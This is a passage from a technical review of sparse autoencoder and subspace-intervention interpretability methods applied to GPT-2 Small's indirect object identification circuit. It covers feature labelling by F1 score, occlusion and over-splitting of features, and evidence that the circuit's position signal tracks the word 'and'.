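In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a good subspace may include some of these directions. They consider such directions to be facts about how a network represents things.

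Their main example is the toy network's third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of the direction (0, 0, 1) has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from 1 to 5 along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

But the example depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that the remainder spans, which means stretching the remainder back to length one. Direct substitution then gives an output of 5 again, so the discrepancy vanishes, although Wu and colleagues say that stretching makes it larger. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ also passes after stretching, because with only one output, whatever remains of any direction points the same way. The result therefore doesn't vindicate the test in the toy network, and the toy network can't show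 whether the test works in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also point out that only 4.2% of predictions flipped. They routinely see much higher accuracies in their own work, around 85% in one study of a larger model, so they interpret this result as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is a better measure for a single component, because several components usually share a signal and three with this effect would flip the prediction. Their argument is reasonable for IOI, where the signal comes from four heads.

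The deeper disagreement is about what counts as the true mechanism. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry Pos and cancel each other out, in which case editing one would reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't strictly rule this out and that there is no settled definition of a true explanation. They think it's unlikely because the same reasoning would imply such a pair in every MLP layer along the path. Their best evidence seems to be the success with random weights, since a layer that has learned nothing can hardly contain a learned position signal.

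The outputs of attention heads are less exposed to this failure. The output matrix maps a head's 64-dimensional output into 768 dimensions, so it normally maps no direction to zero, though part of the output may still have no effect on later heads. Conditional means are safer still, because a dormant direction has the same value whatever the variable is. Every conditional mean therefore equals the overall mean along that direction, and the supervised vectors contain none of it. An SAE is likewise unlikely to learn a direction along which its training data do not vary.

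### Random dictionaries and untrained models

Checks with random components test whether a score depends on anything learned. Besides interpretability and editing, Korznikov and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions worsen when reconstructions from their partly random SAEs replace the real activations. SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder did only modestly worse than fully trained ones. When the decoder vectors could move slightly from their random starting points, the SAEs matched standard trained ones and sometimes beat them. In a test that predicts a concept from five features at a time, the gaps were 3 to 8%.

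These experiments used other models and general measures, so they are only indirect evidence about attention dictionaries for IOI. The direct evidence comes from Makelov and colleagues, who ran their frozen-decoder test on the circuit's own heads and found that random directions gave much less control.

Another approach is to randomise the model instead of the dictionary, as in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). If features from an untrained network look as interpretable as those from a trained one, the metric can't be measuring what the network has learned to compute. Circuit-based tests largely avoid this objection, because an untrained model can't do IOI and has no systematic logit difference for a dictionary to preserve.

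### What each baseline controls for

| Baseline | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Conditional means | whether a small edit with fixed vectors can change the variable at that place |
| Swapping whole heads | whether dividing up a head's output adds anything to picking the right head |
| Mask over raw coordinates | whether the dictionary helps, or only the supervised choice of what to swap |
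| DAS | how much control a linear subspace offers when training targets the output |
| SAE with frozen random directions | whether the learned directions matter |
| Untrained transformer | whether the score depends on anything the model learned |

The first and fifth comparisons have been made for an SAE on the IOI heads. Mueller and colleagues ran the second, third and fourth methods on the S-inhibition heads, but they did not test an SAE alongside them, and their score differed from the one Makelov and colleagues used for control. It is therefore unknown whether the gated and top-K SAEs that nearly match conditional means would also match DAS, or even beat a well-chosen set of raw coordinates.

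## How individual features line up with the circuit's variables

An SAE can pass tests of reconstruction and editing even if nobody knows what its features represent. Using the features to learn what a head does also requires a label for each one, such as "active when Mary is the IO name", and a measure of how well the label fits. Makelov and colleagues searched for such labels automatically at each of the main heads in the IOI circuit, then compared them with the roles that Wang and colleagues had given the heads.

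### Scoring a proposed meaning

The measure is the F1 score, which also guided the interpretation-aware edits. If $F$ is the set of prompts on which a feature is active, and $A$ the set for which a proposed meaning is true, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|A \cap F|}{|A| + |F|}.$$

Suppose Mary is the IO name in 40 prompts and a feature is active on 50 prompts, including 36 of those 40. Its precision is 36/50 = 0.72, its recall is 36/40 = 0.9, and its F1 score for "IO is Mary" is 72/90 = 0.8.

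A score of $\alpha$ guarantees that precision and recall are both at least $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, because neither can exceed 1, which limits how much one can compensate for the other. This minimum is 0.67 at a score of 0.8, the threshold Makelov and colleagues mostly use. It falls to 0.43 at 0.6 and 0.33 at 0.5.

Every feature has one meaning that fits perfectly, namely the list of prompts on which it is active. To avoid such empty labels, Makelov and colleagues allowed only meanings that a person would find simple:

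| Kind of meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Position | the IO name comes first |
| Name in a role | S is John |
| Name in a role, with position | IO is Mary, and she comes first |
| Name in any role | Mary is in the sentence, or is its second name |
| Gender | S is a male name (according to labels from GPT-4) |
| Group of names | IO is Mary, Anna or Jane |

The keys and values of the name movers needed a separate list of candidate variables, because they can't encode which name is IO and which is S. The candidates were the current name, whether it comes first or second, the combination of name and order, and the name's gender.

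To find the best group of names for a feature, Makelov and colleagues ranked the names by their individual F1 scores. They then tried the best name alone, the best two, and so on up to ten, and kept the group with the highest score. A larger group can score worse because each added name brings in prompts on which the feature may be inactive. For many features, the best group had fewer than ten names. In the first version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues allowed up to 30 names for SAEs trained on OpenWebText.

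With so many candidates, some will fit a feature by chance, but only weakly. Ten of the 216 names cover about 5% of prompts, so a feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.05 for a typical group of ten names. Picking the ten best-fitting names would raise the score somewhat, but it would still be far below 0.8.

Common meanings are more of a problem. The IO name comes first in about half of all prompts, so a feature that is active on every prompt has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for this meaning. It scores 0.67, even though its activity gives no information about the name's position. Makelov and colleagues give this as a reason for requiring high scores.

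The score can also be too low. It ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is weakly active everywhere and strongly active only for Mary scores badly, even though strong activation identifies her. The score also requires both high precision and high recall, so a feature with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.02 scores only 0.04. Yet if Mary is the IO name in one prompt out of 216, seeing this feature active would raise the chance that she is the IO name to one half.

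Another limitation is that the search never combines several features to match one value, although it does combine several names into a label for one feature. If ten features divided up the prompts in which the IO name comes first, each could have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1. Each would then score 0.18, even though together they would match that meaning exactly.

### What the features at each head represent

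Makelov and colleagues found many features with scores above 0.8, and task SAEs and full-distribution SAEs had similar kinds of interpretable features. Only some of the full-distribution SAEs' features were active on IOI prompts. The number with a good label ranged from 25 to 1,176 per activation. The supervised dictionary needs only 434 vectors for all the values of IO, S and Pos, so an SAE with 1,176 labelled features must represent the same names in several overlapping ways.

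| Activation | What the circuit predicts | Features found |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token outputs | Pos | almost only S in layer 0; also position in head 3.0 |
| Induction outputs | Pos | position |
| S-inhibition values and outputs | S and Pos | the repeated name; position |
| Name mover queries | S and Pos, plus IO in head 10.0 | apparently only Pos |
| Name mover keys | name and position | position, and name with position |
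| Name mover values | name | name |
| Name mover outputs | IO | IO |

Makelov and colleagues conclude that the features agree with the known role of every head. Most of the table supports this, but the duplicate-token heads fit less well. Wang and colleagues' patching experiments showed that later heads make little use of the name in the duplicate-token heads' outputs, yet the features in layer 0 are nearly all names.

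Both findings can be correct. A duplicate-token head attends to the first "John" and copies what it finds there, which includes the name. Later heads can already get the name from the second "John", so they may not need this copy. The F1 score measures what information an activation contains, and patching measures what the model does with it. The S features probably describe the activation accurately, but someone who had only the labels would misunderstand what these heads contribute to IOI.

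The supervised dictionary shows that the name movers' queries also carry S, but the full-distribution SAEs seem to have no features for it there.

The labels also suggest differences between heads of the same class. Features of induction head 6.9 mostly indicate which name comes second, while those of 5.5 and 5.8 are active when the IO name comes first. Head 5.9 has some position features that don't depend on which name is repeated. S-inhibition head 7.3 is the only head with many gender features. The contrast between keys and values in the name movers fits their job of finding a name by its position and then copying it. Makelov and colleagues call these observations exploratory, and they did not test the individual differences with interventions.

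Makelov and colleagues also checked whether some features keep their meaning on ordinary web text. One example, from the output of name mover 9.9, scores 0.95 for the single name Ashley. Another scores 0.86 for a group of 23 names. This is apparently the feature they describe as active for IO names that start with E. The label is approximate, since only 12 of the 23 names start with E and the others include Jeremiah, Keith and Paige. On web text, the feature is active just before words starting with E, mostly because of earlier words that start with E, and it raises the logits of such words. This is good evidence that the feature has a use outside IOI prompts, though Makelov and colleagues call the evidence from web text anecdotal.

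### Removing features by their scores

Makelov and colleagues tested whether the well-labelled features matter for the output by removing features from the activations of vanilla task SAEs according to their best F1 score. In one test, they subtracted every active feature that scored below a threshold to see whether the remaining features were enough for the task. In the opposite test, they subtracted every feature at or above the threshold.

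At a threshold of 0.6, keeping only the higher-scoring features often preserved much of the logit difference, and removing them often destroyed much of it. So most of the signal in these SAEs is in features for which the search found a reasonable label. But the threshold is low enough that a feature that is always active would count as interpretable, since it scores 0.67 for Pos. Both tests also subtract features from the activation, which leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If that error contains part of the signal, the model can still use it, which makes the keeping test easier to pass and the removal test harder, so success in the removal test is stronger evidence.

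Makelov and colleagues also mixed features from two prompts in the outputs of the name movers. Suppose the model is running on a prompt with Mary as the IO name, and the other prompt has Anna. They took the features scoring above a threshold from Anna's prompt and the rest from Mary's, patched in the resulting reconstruction, and checked whether the model now predicted Anna. It usually did with a threshold of 0.6, but much less often with 0.7 or 0.8, so features with middling scores carry important information about the name.

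They also tried the reverse, keeping the high-scoring features from Mary's prompt and taking all the others from Anna's. This time even the features above 0.8 were enough for the model to keep predicting Mary, although the same kind of features from Anna's prompt had not been enough to produce Anna. Both patched activations combine the high-scoring features of one prompt with the low-scoring features of the other, so the difference presumably comes from the rest of the model, which is still processing Mary's prompt and probably makes her name more likely. The second result is therefore weaker evidence that the best-labelled features carry most of the information about the name.

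### Why features need not match the variables one to one

A dictionary can be useful without having one feature for each value of IO, S and Pos. Makelov and colleagues compare several hypothetical dictionaries to show how simple matching of features to values can fail.

In the dictionary that represents a name by its usual gender plus a correction, F1 matching works well because the correction for Mary is active exactly when Mary is the IO name. Comparing directions works poorly, as an example shows. If the gender vector is (3, 0) and Mary's correction is (0, 1), the supervised vector for Mary corresponds to their sum, (3, 1). The correction's cosine similarity with this sum is only 0.32, so the correction would look like a poor match.

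A dictionary can also use features for overlapping sets of names. For example, the names could be arranged in a circle, with one feature for each pair of neighbours. If Mary is between Jane and Anna, the dictionary represents Mary as the sum of the features for "Jane or Mary" and "Mary or Anna". No other name has the same combination, and S and Pos can keep their own features. But each of these features is also active for another name, so its F1 score for Mary is 0.67. More generally, a feature shared by $m$ equally common names scores $2/(m+1)$ for each of them, which is 0.5 for three names and 0.18 for ten. Allowing groups as labels solves this problem because the feature for "Mary or Anna" scores 1 for that pair.

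The worst case is a dictionary with one feature for every combination of IO, S and Pos. Mary is the IO name in 430 combinations (215 repeated names times two positions), so each of those features detects Mary as the IO name with perfect precision but a recall of 1/430.

| Dictionary | Best F1 for "IO is Mary" | What an edit from Mary to another name replaces |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per value | 1 | one feature |
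| Gender plus correction | 1 | one feature, or two if the gender changes |
| Overlapping pairs | 0.67 | at most two features |
| One feature per combination | 0.005 | one feature, which is the whole reconstruction |

A low score for single names can have a harmless cause, such as features that represent groups of names, or a serious one, such as features that each memorise a whole prompt. Telling them apart requires allowing groups as labels and measuring how much of the activation an edit replaces.

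Makelov and colleagues judge that both kinds of trained SAE most resemble the dictionary with overlapping sets of names, and the feature for 23 names fits this description. However, this judgment is an overall impression that they don't support with a measurement, and it has exceptions. The feature for Ashley represents a single name, and in the queries of head 10.0, task SAEs have a separate feature for most IO names.

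Makelov's later search for better SAEs supports the warning about comparing directions. Gated SAEs were better for editing than vanilla ones, but their feature directions were slightly less similar to the supervised vectors. For both types, the similarity was considerable for IO and lower for Pos.

### Occlusion: one variable hides another

The queries of head 10.0 encode both the IO name and the S name, and both affect the output, so a good dictionary for these queries should represent both. Makelov and colleagues found that their task SAEs consistently learned features for individual IO names but very few for S names. They call this feature occlusion.

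The researchers suspected they had trained the SAEs badly, so they varied the settings widely. They used 100,000 training prompts, more than there are combinations of IO, S and Pos, and trained for up to 6,000 passes through the data. The table gives the share of the 216 names for which at least one feature had an F1 score of 0.5 or more.

| Sparsity penalty | IO, 1,024 features | IO, 8,192 features | S, 1,024 features | S, 8,192 features |
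|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 63% | 1% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 81% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best SAE found features for 85% of IO names, while no SAE found features for more than 10% (22) of the S names. A shortage of features probably doesn't explain this gap, because the largest dictionary has about 19 times as many features as the supervised one. The penalties tested are far apart, and a value between 1.0 and 4.0 might do a little better, but it would have to improve the result for S names enormously to close the gap.

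The F1 threshold is also lenient, since a feature shared by three equally common names can still reach 0.5. Features shared by four or more names would not be counted, so the SAEs could still hold some information about S in those features. But edits of S with vanilla task SAEs also seemed to fail in the name movers' queries, and those edits could use any active feature, whatever its label. It is therefore more likely that the SAEs represent S badly than that the F1 score misses a good representation.

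Makelov and colleagues suspected that the length of the vectors was responsible, because in these queries the supervised vectors for IO names are on average slightly longer than those for S names. A simplified calculation shows how length could matter. Suppose that an activation contains a vector of length $m$, at right angles to everything else, and that an SAE represents it with strength $f$. This costs $(m-f)^2 + \lambda f$, where $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty. The cost is lowest at $f = m - \lambda/2$. Leaving the vector out costs $m^2$, so including it lowers the loss by

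$$m^2 - \Big(\lambda m - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\Big) = \Big(m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2.$$

With a penalty of 1, vectors of lengths 3 and 2.5 lower the loss by 6.25 and 4. With a penalty of 4, they lower it by 1 and 0.25, so the longer vector saves four times as much as the shorter one. A larger penalty can therefore turn a small difference in length into a large relative difference in how much a feature lowers the loss. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as creating competition, in which a feature can be strong only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

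This calculation does not include a variable's effect on the model's output. IO and S have about the same influence on the logit difference in head 10.0, but standard SAE training depends only on their contribution to the activation. But because both savings are positive, an SAE with thousands of spare features should still benefit from learning the S names. The calculation therefore explains a preference for IO better than it explains the near absence of S.

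To test the role of length directly, Makelov and colleagues shortened the IO vectors and trained new SAEs on the altered activations. If a prompt has IO name $x$, they replaced its activation with

$$a_\alpha(p) = a(p) - \alpha\, u_{IO=x},$$

where $\alpha = 0$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole vector. They used 1,024 features and a penalty of 0.2, settings that had given features for 38% of IO names and 1% of S names in the sweep. As $\alpha$ increased, the number of IO names with a feature fell and the number of S names rose steadily.

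This is good evidence that the IO vectors prevent the SAE from learning S names, since the S vectors did not change. It is weaker evidence that the length of the IO vectors is the reason, because as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the intervention also removes the information about the IO name, which leaves the SAE with one fewer variable to represent.

A toy model isolates the effect of length better. Makelov and colleagues made each artificial activation by adding two random vectors in a 64-dimensional space, one from a set representing IO names and one from a set representing S names. They scaled each set to match the average length of the corresponding real vectors, then trained SAEs with 512 to 2,048 features and a wide range of penalties and learning rates. Using an F1 threshold of 0.9, they easily found one SAE feature for each of the longer vectors but had more difficulty with the shorter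 ones.

At lower thresholds the difference shrinks and eventually disappears. In the toy model, the SAEs still learn features for shorter vectors, though less exact ones. In head 10.0, however, most S names have no feature that reaches even a threshold of 0.5. So length probably contributes to occlusion without fully explaining it. The toy vectors have random directions and always appear at the same strength, whereas real S vectors might resemble each other more or vary with the rest of the sentence.

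Overlap between vectors is another possible cause. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* argues that when a direction mixes many true features, the SAE recovers them too weakly, and in severe cases not at all. It proposes a form of reweighting as a remedy. The supervised vectors must overlap somewhat, but it isn't known whether S vectors overlap more than IO vectors do.

Two papers report related problems that activation size causes for SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in some models a single direction dominates the activations, and that reconstructing it accurately can hide large errors in everything else. Letting this direction bypass the SAE improved the reconstruction of the remaining content. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that a standard SAE used most of its capacity to detect an activation's overall size. Only 13.4% of its 64,450 working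 features mainly encoded a direction. An SAE that scores features by cosine similarity, which ignores length, did 14.6% better at predicting concepts from a few features, even when both SAEs reconstructed the activations equally well.

It is unclear whether either remedy would help head 10.0. Ignoring the length of the whole activation leaves the ratio between the IO and S parts unchanged. Bypassing one dominant direction would help only if the IO vectors shared one, and the vectors for 216 different names probably point in many directions. The closest equivalent for this head is the experiment that subtracts the IO vectors, but it requires labels, which an unsupervised method is meant to do without.

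### Over-splitting: many features for one variable

Pos has only two values, so two features would be enough to represent it. Makelov and colleagues found that their task SAEs consistently split it into ten or more features in the queries of head 10.0. Each of these features is active on a small set of prompts with the same position. The sets mostly don't overlap, and the prompts in a set have nothing else obvious in common.

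Such features get low F1 scores for Pos because each covers few of the relevant prompts. They could still be useful for editing. If the sets of prompts they cover don't overlap, only one of the features is active on a given prompt, and a single swap with a feature for the other position changes Pos. But nobody could predict from a label which feature will be active.

SAEs might split Pos because they memorise accidental patterns in the training data or end up in arbitrary solutions that depend on their starting values. To check this, Makelov and colleagues compared the Pos features of SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds, and of SAEs trained on different datasets. In both comparisons, the features were more similar than chance would predict. This suggests that these accidents don't fully explain the split, but the evidence is weak because they give no numbers, and features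 that are mostly different could still be more similar than random ones.

A second toy model supports a different explanation, which is that splitting lowers the training loss. Each artificial activation is one of two opposite points, $\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus random noise:

$$a = \pm\mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I_{100}), \qquad \|\mu\|_2 = 2.$$

The sign corresponds to Pos. Someone who knew $\mu$ could tell the two groups apart in about 98% of cases, and the obvious dictionary has one feature for each group. Makelov and colleagues trained an SAE with only two features, and it found approximately this solution for penalties between 1 and 3. With a weaker penalty, both features were often active on almost every case. With a stronger one, often neither feature was active on any case.

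They then compared this ideal two-feature SAE with an untrained SAE whose 1,000 feature directions they drew at random from a scaled version of the same distribution. A threshold kept each feature inactive unless the activation pointed sufficiently in its direction. They searched for the best threshold and encoder scale at each penalty for the two-feature SAE, but fixed the threshold for the random one and searched only for the best scale. The random SAE had a lower total loss than the ideal one across the penalties they examined.

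This works because most of the activation is noise. The noise has an expected squared length of 100, compared with 4 for $\mu$. Two features along the line between the groups can't reconstruct anything in the other 99 dimensions, so they leave an expected squared error of at least 99 even if they identify the group perfectly. A few of the 1,000 random directions happen to resemble the noise in any given case, and using them removes part of that error.

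Using a random, untrained SAE also answers the objection that more data would solve the problem. A trained SAE depends on its training data, so no experiment with a finite dataset can show what unlimited data would produce. Because the random SAE needs no training data, its average loss on new samples estimates its loss on unlimited data. If this loss is lower than the two-feature solution's, that solution can't be the best one for an SAE with 1,000 features, however much data there is. When Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with many features on this toy data, they also got solutions with many active features.

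The toy model shows that the objective alone can cause over-splitting. It doesn't show that this happens in head 10.0, where the variation around Pos includes names and other content and is far from uniform noise. Makelov and colleagues also point out that splitting isn't necessarily a failure of the SAE, since the best sparse description of these activations might not include a two-valued position. But exchanging one supervised vector is enough to change Pos, so the split features are at least more complicated than control requires.

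The sparsity penalty can't prevent this splitting, because it depends on the features active in each case, not on how many different features the SAE uses over the whole dataset. Ten features each active on a tenth of the prompts incur the same penalty as one feature active on all of them at the same strength. Fixing the number of active features, as a top-K SAE does, doesn't help either, because a larger dictionary never raises the lowest possible error. A smaller dictionary would limit the splitting, but in the sweep on head 10.0 smaller dictionaries also found fewer of the names. An SAE that has to represent 216 names and a two-valued position in the same activation may have no dictionary size that suits both.

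## What the position signal in indirect object identification turned out to be

Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the position signal affects GPT-2 Small's answer, but they did not find out what it encodes. They suspected that the duplicate-token heads copy the position of the token's earlier occurrence. They did not have time to test this by checking whether the heads copy information from the positional embeddings, the vectors that GPT-2 adds to each token to mark its place in the text.

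The position signal could encode a token's place in the text, but there are other candidates. Changing the start of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" to "When John and Mary" moves the first "John" two tokens closer to the start of the text and two tokens further from the second "John". It also makes the first "John" the first of the two names instead of the second, and puts it before "and" instead of after it. Wang and colleagues reversed the position by swapping the names, which changes all four things at once in a sentence like this one, so the large effect of the swap is consistent with any of them.

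### Three features in layer 5

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal with their SAE for layer 5, a layer that contains induction heads and that the SAE reconstructs well enough for IOI. They wrote the layer's $z$ vectors at the second "John" as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term for whatever the SAE misses. This sum equals the real activation exactly, so inserting it changes nothing. They then set one feature at a time to zero and recorded the change in the logit difference. Because the error term stays in place, any change must come from the missing feature.

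Hundreds of features are active at this position on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had a comparatively minor effect. Kissane and colleagues also used path patching to measure how each feature affects the output through the values of the S-inhibition heads, and the same three stood out. These three features therefore act along the route expected from the known circuit.

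To find out what the features represent, Kissane and colleagues looked at the texts on which each one is most active. All three are active on repeated tokens and depend on an "and" next to the earlier occurrence. Two matter most when the repeated name comes first in the sentence, and the third when it comes second. They found similar features the same way in layer 6, which contains induction head 6.9, and in layer 3, which contains duplicate-token head 3.0.

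| Layer | Feature | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7515 and 27535 | a repeated token that earlier came before "and" |
| 5 | 44256 | a repeated token that earlier came after "and" |
| 6 | 17410 | an exact or approximate repeat of a token that earlier came before "and" |
| 6 | 13836 | a repeated name that earlier came before "and" |
| 3 | 7803 | a repeated token that earlier came next to "and" or "or" |

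Kissane and colleagues chose the features by their effect on the logit difference, without looking for "and", and interpreted them afterwards. That "and" recurs in three layers is therefore some evidence that the interpretation is right. However, they describe their interpretation of the features as shallow.

Their description of the layer 3 feature also contradicts itself. In the label, "and" comes after the earlier occurrence, but in their comment on the example texts, it comes before. The examples support the comment. In one, the feature is active on "Flores" in a passage that earlier contains "and Flores drove to". We would also expect this from the architecture, because a duplicate-token head reads from the earlier occurrence itself, and a transformer like GPT-2 computes each position only from the tokens up to that point. The vector at the first "John" can therefore contain information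 about an "and" before it, but not about one after it.

Removing features one at a time can miss some that matter, because one feature can compensate for the loss of another, just as heads can. Kissane and colleagues later found a fourth feature in layer 5, number 3047, which is active on a repeated token when its earlier occurrence followed "and". It contributes to the name movers' attention, although the ablations had identified only the other three.

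### Two tests that do not need an SAE

Based on these features, Kissane and colleagues hypothesized that the position signal depends solely on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". They tested this by patching, without using the SAEs. In each test, they ran the model on an ordinary IOI prompt but replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt.

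One test replaced the names in the prompt with other random names, added filler text such as "It was a nice day" at the start, which moved every name to a later position, and added more filler between the two occurrences of the repeated name, which changed the distance between them. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The only change in the other test was replacing "and" with "alongside".

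| Possible content of the signal | Names, positions and spacing changed | "and" changed to "alongside" |
|---|---|---|
| Which name is repeated | altered | same |
| Its position in the text | altered | same |
| Distance to its repetition | altered | same |
| Whether it is the first or second name | same | same |
| Whether it came before or after "and" | same | altered |
| **Logit difference preserved** | **93%** | **43%** |

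The percentages are relative to zero ablation of the same outputs. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the intact model and 0.5 when the outputs of both layers are set to zero at this position. Preserving 93% would mean a logit difference of 0.5 + 0.93 × 3.0 = 3.29, and preserving 43% would mean 1.79.

The 93% result rules out the position in the text and the distance between the two occurrences as the main content of the signal. If later heads relied on either, activations from such a different prompt should have hurt performance more. The small loss also agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that changing the repeated name in the induction and duplicate-token heads had little effect. But this test doesn't separate the order of the names from their relation to "and", because both stay the same.

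Changing "and" to "alongside" does separate them. If the signal only recorded that John is the second name in the sentence, this change should make no difference, since John is still second. But it removes more than half of what these layers contribute to the logit difference, which also rules out a pure order signal.

The damage might come from "alongside" making the sentence unusual, since unusual activations do damage regardless of what they encode. Kissane and colleagues partly address this by trying five other replacements.

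| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference preserved |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

("Alongside" is the replacement from the main test; the unrounded value is 43.6%.)

All six replacements reduce the logit difference considerably, including the comma, which is not unusual between two names. A better control would be to replace another word in the sentence, such as "went", with an equally unusual one. If that left the logit difference nearly intact, general oddness could not explain the loss.

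### What the remaining 43% might be

The replacement left 43% of the signal, though one might expect it to leave none if the signal depended solely on "and". There are at least three possible reasons.

The features may still respond, more weakly, to words that work like "and". The layer 3 feature is also active near "or" and "&", and "plus", probably the closest to "and" in meaning, preserves the most. On this account, the signal represents two things joined in a list or pair, and "and" is the most common way to join them. The comma fits this account less well because it also joins items in a list but preserves only 35%.

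Some of the signal may also encode the order of the names. Any part of it that doesn't depend on the joining word should survive all six replacements, so its share is roughly at most 29%, the lowest value. This assumes that the replacements only remove information and don't push the model towards the wrong name.

The baseline is a third possible reason. An altered prompt still supplies general content that zero ablation removes, so it can preserve part of the logit difference without any position signal. Suppose that in the example above, replacing the outputs with an average left a logit difference of 1.5 instead of 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the "alongside" test would preserve only about 15%, while the test with three changes would preserve about 90%. Kissane and colleagues report these two tests only relative to zero ablation, so it is unclear how much of the 43% comes from the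 position signal.

The patches also leave the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 untouched. These heads keep sending their own signal from the ordinary prompt, which limits how far the logit difference can fall. This limit also affects the zero-ablation baseline, so it doesn't account for the 43% by itself. But it does mean the percentages describe only what layers 5 and 6 add, not the position signal of the whole circuit.

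The evidence is therefore strong that "and" matters and that position in the text and distance hardly do, but weaker that the relation to "and" is the only thing that matters. A more direct test would use a sentence like "Mary waited while John and Anna went to the store", where John is the second name but comes before "and". If "and" determines the signal, activations from this sentence should affect the name movers in the same way as those from "When John and Mary went to the store".

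### How the name movers use it

Kissane and colleagues also traced how the layer 5 features affect the name movers' attention. They chose a single path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9, and looked at its contribution to the attention score between the final "to" and the second name in the sentence. They split the layer 5 output into SAE features, and did the same for the residual stream at the second name, using SAEs that one of the team, Joseph Bloom, had trained separately. Each pair of features then contributes

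$$s_{ij} = f_i\, g_j \; d_i\, W_{OV}\, W_{QK}\, e_j^\top$$

to the score, apart from scaling. Here $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the strength and direction of a layer 5 feature (after the layer's output matrix), and $g_j$ and $e_j$ are those of a feature at the second name. $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices of head 8.6, and $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices of head 9.9. The method needs no SAE for layer 8, where Kissane and colleagues' SAE reconstructs IOI activations badly.

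Eight of the many possible feature pairs explain 62% of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts. They combine the four layer 5 features for repeated tokens that came before or after "and", on the query side, with two features that are active on names after "and", on the key side. All the pairs that involve an SAE error term together explain about 15%.

The sign of the contribution depends on the order of the names:

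| Sentence begins | Earlier "John" | Second name | Effect on attention to the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John" | after "and" | John, the wrong answer | lowers it |
| "When John and Mary" | before "and" | Mary, the right answer | raises it |

In the first case, the S-inhibition head turns attention away from the repeated name. In the second, it turns attention towards the correct name, which Kissane and colleagues call IO-boosting. Both cases need only one property of the key, that a name comes after "and", because the query determines whether this property attracts or repels attention. This resembles the supervised dictionary, where the two vectors for Pos are exact opposites if both orders are equally common. An SAE has to use separate features for the two directions because its activations can't be negative.

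Boosting one name is similar to inhibiting the other, because the ratio of two attention weights after the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores. Raising Mary's score by one changes the ratio between the names exactly as much as lowering John's by one. However, raising Mary's score also takes attention away from the other words in the sentence, which lowering John's does not.

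There is less evidence for this part of the account than for the role of "and" itself. It covers only one of several paths from the induction heads to the name movers, and Kissane and colleagues checked it by measuring how much variance the feature pairs explain, rather than with an experiment that doesn't use SAEs. Since the analysis covers only the second name, it could have missed features that affect attention to the first.

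### A second group finds "and" features

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, found features related to "and" in the same model with a different method. They trained their own SAEs on the attention outputs and replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, a variant of an SAE that predicts the layer's output from its input. With the attention patterns held fixed, each feature is a weighted sum of earlier features, passed through a ReLU. They can therefore trace how much every earlier feature contributes to an output without removing anything. They work backwards from the output, dropping features with small contributions.

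They applied this to one IOI sentence in both orders. The important heads were much the same for both, and largely the ones Wang and colleagues had found, but the features were completely different.

When John comes first, "Mary" activates what Ge and colleagues call a consecutive entity feature, because the name comes after "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature that raises the logit of "and". At the final "to", another feature uses this information to look for an entity that came after "and", and the name mover then copies "Mary". When Mary comes first, "Mary" instead activates a "center entity" feature, which GPT-4 described as marking people or objects likely to be the main topic of the text. The repeated "John" suppresses the search for a name after "and", and the model retrieves the central entity.

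When John comes first, the two accounts match closely. Both have a feature at the second "John" that depends on the earlier "John and", and a feature that marks "Mary" as coming after "and". When Mary comes first, both include a signal against the name after "and", but only Ge and colleagues report a feature that favours the first name. The accounts may be compatible, because Kissane and colleagues did not examine attention to the first name in this way.

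Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous and warn that it may not hold for other inputs. They did not test the "and" features by changing the prompts. The agreement between the two groups is still useful because they trained separate SAEs and selected features differently, but it is not fully independent evidence, since both studied GPT-2 Small and trained their SAEs on OpenWebText. Kissane and colleagues also credit Keith Wynroe with related, independent observations.

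The induction feature that raises the logit of "and" suggests a simple origin for part of the signal. When John comes first, the induction heads attend to "and", which ordinary induction would predict as the next token. Here the prediction is wrong, because "gave" comes next, but later heads could use the same information to tell that John came before "and". Wang and colleagues' pointer would then be the normal output of induction, used for another purpose. The two layer 6 features also fit this explanation, since both are active on tokens that earlier came before "and".

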